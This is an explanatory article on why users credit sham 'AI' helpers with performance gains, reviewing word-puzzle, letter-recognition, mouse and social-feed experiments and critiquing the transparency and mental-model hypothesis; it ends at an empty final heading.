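# When users credit an AI system with better performance: the role of perceived transparency and mental models

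## What it means to credit a system with a performance gain

An adaptive system uses data about its user to adjust things like the difficulty of a task or the help it offers. Examples include tutoring programs that choose the next exercise based on a pupil's earlier answers and video games that get easier when a player struggles. People who use such a system often believe that it improved their performance. They may be right, but they may also credit a system that did nothing or fail to notice that one helped. These beliefs matter to anyone who builds or tests AI products, because a common way to find out whether a product helps is to ask people who have just used it.

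In the word-puzzle experiments in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people unscrambled letters into English words against a clock in a web browser. The instructions said that a helper would choose easier puzzles after a run of mistakes and harder ones after correct answers, but the helper adjusted nothing. A participant who reported after twenty puzzles that the helper made a difference could not directly see whether it had adjusted anything, and had only the description, the puzzles and a feeling about how the task went to judge by.

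### Expecting, rating, gaining and crediting

Performance expectancy is how well users expect to do with a system, measured before they use it. Kosch and colleagues asked participants how well they thought they would do compared with the other groups, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). A performance rating is a judgement, made after use, of how well the user or the system did. The NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, includes a rating of the user's performance: "How successful were you in accomplishing what you were asked to do?" Actual gain is the measured difference in results that the system's function causes. Credited gain is the improvement that a user says the system caused.

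A questionnaire's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. UTAUT, a widely used model of why people accept new technology, has a scale called "performance expectancy", which sounds like a forecast. But Kosch and colleagues gave it to people after they had used the assistant, and one of its items reads "Using the assistant increases my productivity." People who agree with that item are crediting the assistant with a gain.

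It is easy to slide from rating one's own performance as good to crediting the system for it. Suppose someone solves fourteen of the twenty puzzles. If they say "I did well", they are comparing fourteen with some standard, perhaps what they had hoped for or what they imagine other people manage. If they say "The system made me do better", they are comparing fourteen with the number they would have solved that afternoon without the system, which nobody can observe in a single sitting. A keen crossword solver can therefore be right to say "I did well" but wrong to credit the system, while someone who solves six and feels bad about it may have solved two of them only because the system helped.

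What counts as a gain also depends on the system's purpose. A working helper that gives people easier puzzles will raise the number they solve without making them better at unscrambling words.

Gain and credit can combine in four ways:

| | The user credits the system | The user gives it no credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Real gain** | A tutoring program notices that a pupil keeps mishandling fractions and sets more of them. The pupil's marks rise as a result, and the pupil thanks the program. | A mouse driver smooths out jerky movements. Its owner hits more small icons and puts it down to a steadier hand. |
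| **No gain** | A puzzle helper adjusts nothing. The person using it reports that it helped. | A shop sells a mouse as "AI-assisted" because one button opens a chatbot. The buyer finds pointing no easier and says so. |

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) cites computer mice sold with chatbots as an example of AI washing, the practice of overstating what the AI in a product does. People who credit a system with a gain it didn't produce can end up paying for and relying on something useless, while those who overlook a real gain can end up switching off something useful. Users can also misjudge the size or direction of an effect. They might credit a system with five extra puzzles when it contributed two, or praise one that slowed them down.

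### The placebo effect

When users credit a system with a performance gain that did not occur, the effect resembles a sugar pill easing a patient's pain. A placebo effect is a change in experience, rating or result caused by users' belief in a system rather than by what it does. Experimenters isolate this effect with sham support, which they describe to users as assistance but which does nothing.

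Crediting a system with a performance gain takes more than expecting one beforehand. Von Felten and colleagues distinguish expectations before a task from placebo responses, which have to appear afterwards in how people experienced the task or how well they did it. Kosch and colleagues similarly require the belief in improvement to last through the interaction.

A little notation keeps belief and function apart. Let R(f, b) be the average result of a group of users, where f is 1 if the system works and 0 if it does not, and b is 1 if the users believe in it and 0 if they do not. A conventional user study compares a new system, which participants know to be new, with a plain baseline. It therefore measures R(1,1) − R(0,0), and this difference is a sum:

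R(1,1) − R(0,0) = actual gain + placebo effect on the result

actual gain = R(1,1) − R(0,1)

placebo effect on the result = R(0,1) − R(0,0)

Researchers can measure R(0,1) only by including a group with sham support, and without that group they cannot separate the two parts of the sum. Drug trials solve the problem by giving one group an inert pill. Kosch and colleagues argue that interface studies need the same control, though they concede that it is harder to arrange because people can often see which interface they have. The same arithmetic works if R stands for a rating.

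Suppose belief in the helper makes someone try harder and solve more puzzles. Under the definition above, there is no actual gain, because the helper's function caused none of the improvement. Yet a person who says "I did better because I had the helper" is telling the truth, and is wrong only about how the helper made the difference.

### What users understand and what they think they understand

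A mental model is a user's idea of what information a system takes in, how it uses that information and what it will do next. Few users have a complete one. A semi-accurate mental model is incomplete or partly wrong, but specific enough to create expectations that the user can check against what the system does. For example, a user might think a word-puzzle system "watches my mistakes and goes easier on me." This user may not know how many mistakes it takes, but would have reason to doubt the idea if three misses were followed by an eight-letter word. "It's some AI thing that helps" is too vague for any puzzle to contradict.

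Words like "transparent" and "explainable" tend to run together several things that a study of credit has to keep apart:

- Disclosed information is what a system or its makers actually reveal about how it works, whether or not users take it in.
- Perceived transparency is how far users feel they can see and understand how the system works.
- Actual understanding is how well a user's mental model fits the system.
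- Verifiability is whether a user can check, from the system's behaviour, that it does what its makers claim.

Kosch and colleagues wrote two descriptions of puzzle helpers that show how far perceived transparency and understanding can diverge. One gave the simple rule about mistakes, which takes a sentence to state and which anyone can test by getting a puzzle wrong on purpose. The other described an AI that reads heart rate and facial expression through a webcam, estimates how stressed the person is, and sets the difficulty to match. This description disclosed a good deal, including some of the science behind it, and participants could see their own camera picture. But it left out the rule that turned stress into difficulty, and few people know their own heart rate from moment to moment, so the description was hard to check. Either description could leave a reader feeling well informed,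 but both helpers were shams, so that reader would have understood very little.

When a performance gain is hard to check, users' beliefs have more influence on whether they credit the system with it. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a paper on telling users how much energy AI models consume, links placebo effects to settings where quality is subjective or hard to validate.

Unlike general information about a system, a post-hoc explanation explains a particular output or adaptation after it happens, such as "You got a short word because you missed the last two." It can correct a user's mental model, or give the user a reason to attribute an ordinary event to the system. A sham helper could attach the same message to a short word that came up by chance.

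### Expectation-confirmation theory

The idea that people judge a product by comparing their experience of it with what they expected comes from consumer research, especially Richard Oliver's work from 1977 on. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry in an online catalogue of theories, lists four components: expectations, perceived performance, disconfirmation and satisfaction. Disconfirmation is positive when a product beats expectations, which tends to satisfy people, and negative when it falls short, which tends to disappoint them. Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) modelled satisfaction as depending on both expectation and disconfirmation, and tested the model in a field study about a flu inoculation.

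Taken literally, the arithmetic has a hole in it. Let E be the expectation, P the perceived performance and S the satisfaction. If disconfirmation is P − E, and satisfaction is the expectation plus the disconfirmation, then

S = E + (P − E) = P

and expectations drop out altogether. Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, a critical review and meta-analysis of this literature, points out the problem. Giving the two terms different weights, a and b, brings expectations back:

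S = aE + b(P − E) = bP + (a − b)E

If a is larger than b, high expectations raise satisfaction even when performance stays the same, which consumer researchers call assimilation. If b is larger, high expectations lower satisfaction because the shortfall affects it more than the expectation does. This is called contrast. If a system provides only sham support, an impressive description should improve its rating under assimilation and lower it under contrast. In his meta-analysis, Schiebler found assimilation, although perceived performance affected ratings more than expectations did.

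Ratings may lean that way because people treat an expectation as a hypothesis and test it with a bias towards confirming it, according to one account in Schiebler's review. Kosch and colleagues suggest something similar for puzzles, where people may give more weight to an easy word that happens to follow a mistake than to all the times nothing of the kind occurred. People may also fall back on their initial expectations when a complex technology is hard to evaluate, according to *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, Newcastle University's overview of the field.

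Oliver avoided the arithmetic by treating disconfirmation as a feeling and asking people directly whether a product had turned out better or worse than expected. Schiebler objects that people can only answer afterwards, from memory, and by then using the product may have changed what they remember expecting. The same objection applies to asking users at the end of a session whether an AI system met their expectations, which is a good reason to record performance expectancy beforehand.

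### The hypothesis of Kosch and colleagues

Expectation-confirmation theory takes it for granted that users have an expectation definite enough to compare with something. Kosch and colleagues asked what it takes to have one when the product is an AI system whose workings are out of sight. Their answer is that "a semi-accurate mental model needs to be established" before expectations can carry over into ratings. Set out as a chain, the hypothesis runs as follows:

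1. **Description.** Someone tells the user what the system does.
2. **Expectation.** The user comes to expect better performance with it.
3. **Semi-accurate mental model.** From the description, and from trying the system out, the user forms an idea of how it works that is definite enough to predict something.
4. **Confirmation or contradiction in use.** The user's experience seems to fit the prediction or to clash with it.
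5. **Rating.** An expectation that use has confirmed carries over into the performance rating, and one that use has contradicted does not.

The third step involves perceived transparency. Kosch and colleagues suggest that more information about a complex system and more practice with it help users build a mental model and may make the system feel more transparent. They also suggest that post-hoc explanations could raise performance ratings.

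There is a large step from Oliver's theory to this chain, because the theory is about satisfaction, and a person can be satisfied with a helper while thinking they did badly. A good rating also may not need a definite expectation. The Newcastle overview gives the example of early versions of Windows, which were slow and unstable. Many people had no fixed idea of how stable an operating system should be, and they still found Windows very useful.

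It is also unclear what "semi-accurate" could mean when the support is a sham. A user with a fully accurate model would know that the system does nothing and would give it no credit. The user's model can therefore be accurate only to the system's description, and "confirmation" can only mean that chance events seemed to fit that description. Users who can check a claim may see it confirmed, but they may also discover that it is false. Elsewhere in the same article, Kosch and colleagues treat the ability to check a system as something that should weaken a placebo effect.

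They proposed the hypothesis as an interpretation when discussing their experiments, and wrote that future studies should test it. They classed the webcam helper as complex and opaque themselves, and did not ask participants how complex they found it. The chain also ends at the rating, and for a rating to become credit, the user still has to attribute the result to the system rather than to their own skill or effort.

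## The word-puzzle experiments behind the hypothesis

Kosch and colleagues proposed their hypothesis because the same sham helper had given different results in two experiments. In Experiment I, people who believed a webcam system was choosing their puzzles rated their performance about the same as people with no helper. In Experiment II, people who believed this rated their performance clearly higher. The helper did nothing in either experiment, and people solved about as many puzzles with it as without it.

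### Experiment I: one arrangement per person

The researchers recruited 369 native English speakers from the US and the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone read about three arrangements: no helper, a helper that adjusted the puzzles to their mistakes, and a helper that adjusted the puzzles to their stress, as read through the webcam. They then learned which arrangement they would have and said how well they expected to do compared with the other groups.

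Participants had 45 seconds for each of twenty puzzles. Everyone got the same words, three to eight letters long, in random order. The name of the arrangement stayed on the screen throughout, and the webcam group saw an animation that made it look as if the camera picture was being analyzed.

The analysis covers the 255 people who remained after Kosch and colleagues dropped anyone who got a comprehension question wrong, solved almost no puzzles or rushed through the task. Seventy-five people failed the comprehension questions, so the results come from people who had read the descriptions with some care, which many users of a real product never do.

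| Experiment I | No helper | Error-based helper | Webcam helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Expected performance, compared with the no-helper group | | higher (r = .24, p = .001) | no clear difference (r = .14, p = .086) |
| Rating after use, compared with the no-helper group | | higher (r = .17, p = .022) | no clear difference (r = .03, p = .673) |
| Puzzles solved | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.6% |
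| "Adapts to my performance" score (5 to 35) | 17.4 | 23.5 | 21.3 |
| "Adapts to my stress" score (5 to 35) | 15.1 | 16.6 | 19.1 |

In this table, r measures how far apart two groups' answers are. An r of .1 is usually considered small, .3 medium and .5 large. The p value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that big if there were no real difference.

Only the error-based group clearly expected to do better than the no-helper group, and only that group rated its performance higher afterwards. The experiment had too little information to tell whether the webcam group's expectations differed from the no-helper group's, because a Bayesian analysis found the answers before use about as likely with a real difference as without one. The webcam group's ratings after use were evidence against a difference, since they were about six times as likely without one as with one.

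Both groups with a helper thought that it had adapted to them. The webcam group also felt that the puzzles had followed their stress levels, but the error-based group did not. Still, the webcam group rated its own performance no higher than people without a helper did. People can evidently believe that a system is responding to them without concluding that it improved their performance.

The UTAUT scale is the questionnaire that comes closest to measuring credit, with items about the assistant making people faster and more productive. Scores run from 4 to 28, and 16 is neutral. The error-based group averaged 14.8 and the webcam group 12.2 (p = .003), so the error-based helper got more credit, but both averages were below neutral. The low scores may be partly due to the items, one of which is about whether the assistant is useful "in my daily life", a poor fit for a puzzle helper used in one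 short session. The no-helper group didn't answer this scale, so there is no baseline.

The table alone doesn't establish that the simple helper produced a placebo effect and the complicated one didn't. As a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, explains, one result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them isn't significant. Another post there, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an example with p values of .005 and .2. Most researchers would call the first result strong evidence and ignore the second, but the two are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from separate experiments of the same size, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either result.

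Kosch and colleagues compared the two helpers directly, averaging the answers from before and after use. The p-value was .080 after correction for multiple comparisons, which suggests a difference but doesn't establish one. The UTAUT scores are better evidence that people judged the two helpers differently.

### Experiment II: both arrangements for everyone

For Experiment II, the researchers recruited 100 new people and analysed the results of 75. They dropped the error-based helper, so each person solved forty puzzles with no helper and forty with the webcam helper. Half of the recruits started with the webcam helper. All the words had five letters, because the groups in Experiment I seemed to differ most on words of medium length. Before the webcam block, people solved five extra puzzles, supposedly to calibrate the AI.

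This time the webcam description had a large effect on expectations. On the seven-point question, people favoured the webcam helper over no helper both before (r = .64) and after using it (r = .45). They estimated that they would solve 24.4 of the forty puzzles with the helper and 21.1 without it.

They actually solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, or 24.5 and 24.3 puzzles. On average, their forecasts were almost exactly right for the webcam block and about three puzzles too low for the other block. They underestimated how well they would do without help, rather than becoming overconfident because of the sham description.

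The placebo effect on the result, R(0,1) − R(0,0) in the notation introduced earlier, was 0.4 percentage points. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 7.7 times as likely under no difference as under some difference. But the estimate is less precise than the researchers planned. They chose the sample size by assuming that the gap between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the averages and test result they report imply about 25. So they could have missed an average gain or loss of two puzzles out of forty.

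Participants also found the webcam block slightly more demanding (a workload score of 71.8 against 66.8), although this difference could be chance (p = .074). A feeling that the helper had made the work lighter therefore doesn't explain the better ratings.

### Did people who expected more solve more?

The descriptions did not change average results, but individuals who expected to do well tended to solve more puzzles. In Experiment I, the correlation between expectation and the share of puzzles solved was .40 in the webcam group, .27 in the error-based group and .12 in the no-helper group. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) In Experiment II, the correlation between each person's difference in expectation across the two blocks and their difference in results was .28. The researchers took these correlations as partial support for the idea that belief in the helper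 improves performance.

A simpler explanation for Experiment I is that people know roughly how good they are at word games. Someone who does crosswords every day will expect to beat the other groups and will probably solve more puzzles, whatever the helper does. That alone should produce about the same correlation in all three groups, but the correlation looks much stronger with the webcam helper. However, each group had about eighty people, so these estimates are rough. A standard test of the difference between .40 and .12 gives a p value of about .06, and for the difference between .40 and .27 it is about .35.

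Experiment II removes differences in skill by comparing people with themselves, but it lets in practice. People forecast their score before each block, so half of the forecasts for the webcam block came from people who had already solved forty puzzles without a helper. Suppose that practice raises a person's score by g puzzles from the first block to the second, and that people notice this and raise their forecast by h. Let s be +1 for someone who used the webcam helper second and −1 for someone who used it first, and let a be the effect of the description on forecasts. Leaving out random variation, and assuming that the helper has no effect at all on results:

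difference in forecast (webcam minus no helper) = a + hs

difference in result (webcam minus no helper) = gs

Half the people have s = +1 and half have s = −1, so practice cancels out of the averages but not out of the correlation. People who used the webcam helper second have a higher forecast and a higher score for that block than people who used it first. The covariance between forecasts and scores is therefore g × h, which is positive whenever people improve with practice and expect to.

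Practice effects of this kind are common. On the letter-recognition task in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), people answered 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

Psychologists have faced the same problem in research on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task. *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* pooled studies that followed the same people over time and found a correlation of .23 between self-efficacy and performance. Once the analysis allowed for a steady trend over time, the correlation shrank to .06 and was no longer significant. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) followed students through exams and other learners through a computer task. Better performance predicted higher self-efficacy later, but not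 the reverse.

The randomised comparison between helper and no helper tests whether belief improves results much better than these correlations do. In Experiment II, the helper raised expectations by more than three puzzles but results by less than a fifth of a puzzle. The estimate is imprecise enough that a small benefit is possible, but the data give no good reason to believe in one.

### What the rating questions asked

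The main finding of Experiment II is about ratings, so it matters what people were rating. Kosch and colleagues print the question they asked before use ("Do you think you will do better compared to the other groups?") but not the one they asked afterwards. They call the answers performance ratings in the text, perceived performance in the figure for Experiment I, and the "perceived usefulness" of the arrangement in the figure for Experiment II.

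The meaning of the Experiment II result depends on whether people rated their own performance or the system's usefulness. If they rated their own performance, they felt they had done better in the webcam block, but they may not have credited the helper for it. If they rated usefulness, the ratings do measure credit, but comparing the blocks is close to meaningless because the other block had no helper, and almost anyone would rate an assistant they believed in above the absence of one.

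The question asked before use also meant something different in each experiment, even if its wording stayed much the same. In Experiment I, "the other groups" included one with a different helper, so a person in the webcam group who thought both helpers probably worked had no particular reason to expect to beat everyone else. In Experiment II, the only alternative was no helper. This difference alone could have made the webcam helper look better in Experiment II.

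Average ratings fell to low levels after the puzzles in both experiments, from 4.1 to 2.9 in Experiment I and from 4.3 to 3.0 in Experiment II. The midpoint of the scale used before the puzzles was 4. In Experiment II, the gap between the webcam helper and no helper stayed about the same size, so ratings after use were roughly 3.6 with the webcam helper and roughly 2.3 with no helper. If the scale still ran from "much worse" to "much better", people thought they had done somewhat badly with the helper and worse without it. Kosch and colleagues call this a "sustained belief of improvement", which sounds much more positive than the ratings were.

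### The transparency explanation

Kosch and colleagues think the webcam helper failed in Experiment I because people did not understand it well enough. They could not try it before the task and had only twenty puzzles to get used to it, so they could not form even a semi-accurate mental model for their experience to confirm. In Experiment II, people had calibration puzzles and twice as many trials with the helper, and they became familiar with the task by doing it in both blocks. All this might have made the system feel more transparent. People did not need this preparation to understand the error-based helper because its rule was simple.

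The explanation is reasonable and would account for the error-based helper's higher UTAUT score, but it depends on a difference in perceived transparency that the researchers assumed and did not measure. The closest measure is an item in another part of the UTAUT questionnaire, "My interaction with the assistant is clear and understandable." That item is about using the assistant, which can be clear even to someone who doesn't understand how the assistant works. It is also only one of four items in an ease-of-use scale, on which the two groups did not differ clearly (p = .102). Experiment II did not include the questionnaire, so there is no evidence that participants found the webcam helper more transparent there than in Experiment I.

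A more serious problem is that most of the difference between the experiments arose before people had used the helper for any length of time. According to the hypothesis, a semi-accurate mental model helps an expectation survive use. In Experiment I, the webcam description had not clearly raised expectations to begin with, so there was little for such a model to preserve. In Experiment II, the gap in expectations was already large before people started the webcam block, when they had done at most a few calibration puzzles with the helper, so the extra trials came too late to explain it.

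The change in ratings during use doesn't favour the explanation either. If transparency protects expectations, people's views of the error-based helper should have fallen less than their views of the webcam helper. In Experiment I, the researchers found the data about fifteen times as likely under an equal fall in all three groups as under unequal falls. They later write that belief in the webcam helper dropped more, citing the UTAUT scores, but people filled in that questionnaire only once, after use, so it cannot show a drop.

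### Other differences between the helpers

The two helpers in Experiment I differed in much more than transparency. The error-based helper used a simple rule and left the camera off. The webcam helper used a neural network, and people saw their own faces while solving puzzles against the clock, which may have made some of them self-conscious. People could also tell from the error-based description that easier words would follow a run of mistakes. From the webcam description, they knew only that the puzzles were supposed to optimise their performance, not when an easier or harder one was due. Any of these differences could have affected how people rated their performance.

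Understanding the error-based rule better need not raise expectations, either. The rule works in both directions and pulls scores towards the middle, so weak players should gain and strong players should lose. A strong player who understood this would have expected to do worse with the helper than without it. Expecting to do better seems to depend on remembering only the half of the rule that helps.

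Kosch and colleagues dropped the error-based helper from Experiment II because people could check what it did, "hence mitigating a potential placebo effect". Yet it was the only helper that had produced a placebo effect in Experiment I. Discussing that experiment, they note that being able to check the helper did not seem to prevent the effect, and they infer from the adaptiveness scores that people never really checked. If they are right, this fits poorly with the hypothesis, which depends on people comparing what happens with what they expect.

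But people may well have checked and found that the helper seemed to work. People fail mostly on hard words, and a random word that follows a hard one will usually be easier. In Experiment I, no word is longer than eight letters, so someone who misses an eight-letter word cannot get a longer one next. Likewise, after they solve an easy word, the next will tend to be harder. The shuffled list would therefore have roughly matched the described rule without any adaptation. If so, a checkable claim can strengthen or weaken a placebo effect, depending on whether chance makes the claim look true.

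This imitation was easiest to see in Experiment I, where anyone could count the letters. In Experiment II, every word had five letters, so people had to judge difficulty by feel. They had more practice with the webcam helper, but without letter count, the clearest clue, it was harder to tell whether the helper was doing anything. It therefore seems unlikely that the better ratings in Experiment II came from people working out how the helper behaved.

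### Using both arrangements

The webcam helper in Experiment II may have succeeded simply because each person judged it alongside having no helper. People who rate two things together tend to look for a difference between them, and here the descriptions supplied one. The calibration puzzles may have added to the effect by leading people to think the AI was tuned to them, which makes a system more impressive without making it easier to understand. This explanation fits the timing of the effect, because the comparison can raise expectations before anyone has used the helper, and it doesn't require a change in perceived transparency.

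Letting people compare conditions evidently doesn't guarantee that a raised expectation will last, though, so it can't be the whole explanation. Von Felten and colleagues also had each person use every condition, but their two sham AI mice raised expectations without improving ratings after use. Their study used different rating scales and a far more familiar task, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

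### An experiment that could decide

If the hypothesis is right, users who have an idea of what the system should do will rate it higher when it appears to do that, while users who have no such idea will not. Rival hypotheses do not predict this. An experimenter could test it with the webcam helper alone. All participants would solve the same puzzles in the same order, with the camera on and an invented "stress reading" beside each puzzle. Half would learn a rule, such as "when your reading is above 60, you get an easier word", and the others would learn only that the AI uses their stress level. Within each half, some people would see readings that fit the rule, high before easy words and low before hard ones, while the rest would see the same readings shuffled.

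Only the invented readings change, so the puzzles could not make one group do better than another. The experimenter would record expectations before the first puzzle and later ask the same question in the past tense, as Kloft and colleagues did, with a separate question about whether the helper had made a difference. Participants would also rate how transparent the system felt and look at a few examples to predict what it would do next. Kloft and colleagues used a questionnaire on how well people feel they can follow a system's processing, but only to check that their groups were comparable.

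If Kosch and colleagues are right, matching readings should help keep ratings from falling in the group that knows the rule and make little difference in the group that doesn't. If people never check whether the readings match, matching should make no difference in either group. If knowing a rule makes a system seem more trustworthy regardless of what it does, the group that knows the rule should give higher ratings even when the readings are shuffled.

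An experimenter could test the more mundane explanation by repeating the study with one group that uses only the webcam helper and another that solves puzzles both with it and without any helper. Both groups would have the same calibration and solve the same number of puzzles with the webcam helper. If a large gap in expectations appeared only in the second group, that would suggest that comparing the two conditions caused it.

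The study would need more participants than the originals. If the two helpers in Experiment I differed by as much as their after-use results suggest (r = .17 and r = .03 against no helper), a direct comparison would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kosch and colleagues had 93 and 78 in those groups. Showing that matching readings matter more to people who know the rule would take even more people, because it requires detecting a difference between two differences.

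## Later tests of support that does nothing

Since the word-puzzle experiments, other researchers have described systems as better or worse than they were and measured some or all of the same three outcomes: expectations, ratings after use and results. The descriptions usually changed what people expected. They changed ratings less often, and there is hardly any good evidence that they changed results.

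### Games and social media feeds

The first experiments of this kind came before the word puzzles. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns told players that a game contained an adaptive AI when it did not. According to von Felten and colleagues, hearing about the AI made players feel more immersed and rate the experience higher. But players can enjoy a game more without thinking they played better.

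Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

One of these settings was a slider for choosing more or less popular posts, and its sham version showed posts at random. It raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, suspected that belief might not be the only cause (*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, 2025). People might enjoy clicking things, like having a control even if they never use it, or find a shuffled feed more interesting. In the new experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working slider, some a sham slider,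 some a button that only swapped the first two threads, and some no control.

The effect nearly disappeared. The largest difference in average satisfaction was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the group with the working slider and the group with a shuffled feed and no control, so the sham slider probably had a smaller effect.

Only 28% of the people with the sham slider used it, which could have hidden an effect on those who did. But in follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, people used the slider in 60% of sessions, and average satisfaction still barely differed between conditions. In the main experiment, people who used the sham slider felt somewhat more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues take this as support for an effect of expectations. However, people chose whether to use the slider, and the researchers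 didn't ask about expectations, because asking can strengthen them.

The original study may have found a larger effect because its feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones. Seeing new posts is useful even if they are selected at random, so some of the apparent placebo effect may have been a real benefit.

### An AI that supposedly made people worse

Kloft and colleagues tested whether a negative description could reverse the effect. They brought 66 people into a lab and analysed the answers of 64. Of these, 33 read that an AI system was unreliable and risky, and had lowered earlier users' performance and raised their stress. The other 31 read that it was reliable and safe, and had improved performance and reduced stress. The AI supposedly used electrodes on participants' fingers to measure their stress and adjust the pace of the task to suit them, but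 the pace actually varied at random.

In each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it. People then pressed a key to choose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. After 50 practice trials presented as calibration, everyone did 200 trials with the AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive", and half the people started with each condition.

People favoured the AI whichever description they had read. Their forecasts and later estimates, averaged together, were 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. They actually got about 180 right with it (90.1%) and 179 without it (89.4%). Like the people who solved word puzzles, they underestimated themselves, especially without the AI.

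Kloft and colleagues call this an "AI performance bias" and conclude that the placebo effect is robust to negative descriptions. Their data support this better for expectations than for ratings after use. One question asked whether people would do better with the AI than without it, or had done so, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply these averages:

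| | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive description | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Negative description | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The two groups started close together, but after the task the group with the negative description had returned to the neutral midpoint of 4. The researchers report no separate test of this later gap, and neither the overall effect of the description nor its change over time passed their threshold for significance, so the gap may be noise. But the group with the positive description also averaged higher on all eight items of a questionnaire about the task and the system, and clearly higher on whether the AI had made the task easier (4.19 against 3.36). If the gap is real, the negative description barely lowered people's initial hopes but made them quicker to lose those hopes.

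The same questionnaire measured credit directly with the item "The AI system improved my performance." The average ratings were 4.19 and 3.96, both about neutral. Participants estimated higher scores with the AI on, but they didn't clearly agree that it had helped them.

### Did the sham AI make people faster?

Kloft and colleagues also found an apparent effect on performance, which the word-puzzle experiments had not. With the AI on, people answered in 604 milliseconds, versus 611 with it off, and were slightly more accurate.

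To explain how people could be both faster and more accurate, the researchers used a drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as the gathering of noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. Let v be the average rate at which evidence builds up and a the distance between the thresholds. If the noise is scaled to 1 and the person starts midway between the thresholds, then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

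Raising *a* makes people more accurate but slower, because they wait for more evidence, while raising *v* makes them both more accurate and faster. With the AI on, estimated *v* was higher and estimated *a* slightly higher, as if people took in the letters faster and were also a little more careful.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers report an effect size of 0.12, so the average difference of 7 milliseconds was 0.12 times the standard deviation of the differences between people's two averages. That standard deviation is therefore about 58 milliseconds. With 58 people in this analysis, the standard error is 58/√58, or about 7.6 milliseconds, which is larger than the effect. The researchers' own margin of error is much narrower because their model uses more than 20,000 separate key presses and accounts for differences in how fast people are, but assumes that the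 AI changes everyone's speed by the same amount. Their description of the drift-diffusion model suggests the same assumption. A new group of people could easily show no effect or the opposite effect.

After learning that the AI was fake, 27 people said they had fully believed in it, 27 said they had partly believed in it and 10 said they had not. The effect on speed didn't depend on these answers. Kloft and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but if belief caused the effect, people who did not believe should have shown less of it. However, because people already knew the AI was fake when they answered, some may have claimed doubts they never had.

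### Reading the bad news properly

The online replication measured only expectations. Ninety people read the negative description, this time of an AI that supposedly analysed their facial expressions, and predicted how well they would do on a task they never performed. Kloft and colleagues required 46 of them to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. The other 44 saw the same questions but could continue regardless of their answers.

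Participants who could continue without understanding the description expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to understand the description expected only about 3 more, which is not clearly different from zero. This second group still leaned towards the AI when asked about overall performance (4.59 out of 7) and speed (61 on a scale where 50 is neutral). The bias therefore seems to come partly from people not understanding the description and partly from their general ideas about AI. One participant expected help from the AI because "it will be programmed to do the task, and I am not."

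The replication had no group with a positive description, so it can't show how much the negative one lowered expectations.

### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with the same office mouse, described in three ways. In one condition, it was just a mouse. In another, a predictive AI supposedly smoothed jerky movements and sped up long ones. In the third, the AI supposedly also used heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat readings from a fake sensor under the left hand. The researchers staged a connection error to make the story believable. None of the students suspected a deception, even when the interviewer asked about it at the end.

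| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload after use (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability after use (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Both labels raised expectations by about two points. The biosensor story was more elaborate and harder to inspect, but it raised expectations no further than the simpler one.

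After use, neither workload nor usability differed reliably. The biggest difference was a ten-point drop in usability for the biosensor mouse, the opposite of what a placebo effect would produce. The drop could be due to chance (p = .10 in the most suitable test), or people may have disliked keeping one hand on a sensor.

Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was almost identical under the three labels. It is the difficulty of a target, in bits, divided by the time it takes to hit it. Smaller and more distant targets are more difficult. Hitting a five-bit target in 0.9 seconds gives about 5.6 bits per second.

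In the interviews, however, people described the mouse with predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster". One said it needed smaller hand movements, and a few complained that it overshot the target. The mouse had not changed, so people were attributing to the AI improvements and faults it couldn't have caused. One participant did wonder, "Maybe I was just more practised."

The ratings and the interviews may disagree because none of the rating scales measured whether people credited the AI with their performance. People rated how successful they were on the workload questionnaire and how easy the system was to use on the usability scale. Before each condition, the researchers asked people how they expected to perform compared with the other configurations, but they didn't repeat this question afterwards. In the interviews, people could say that the AI had helped, though the interviews may also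 have prompted them to look for differences they would not otherwise have mentioned.

### Advertised performance of AI models

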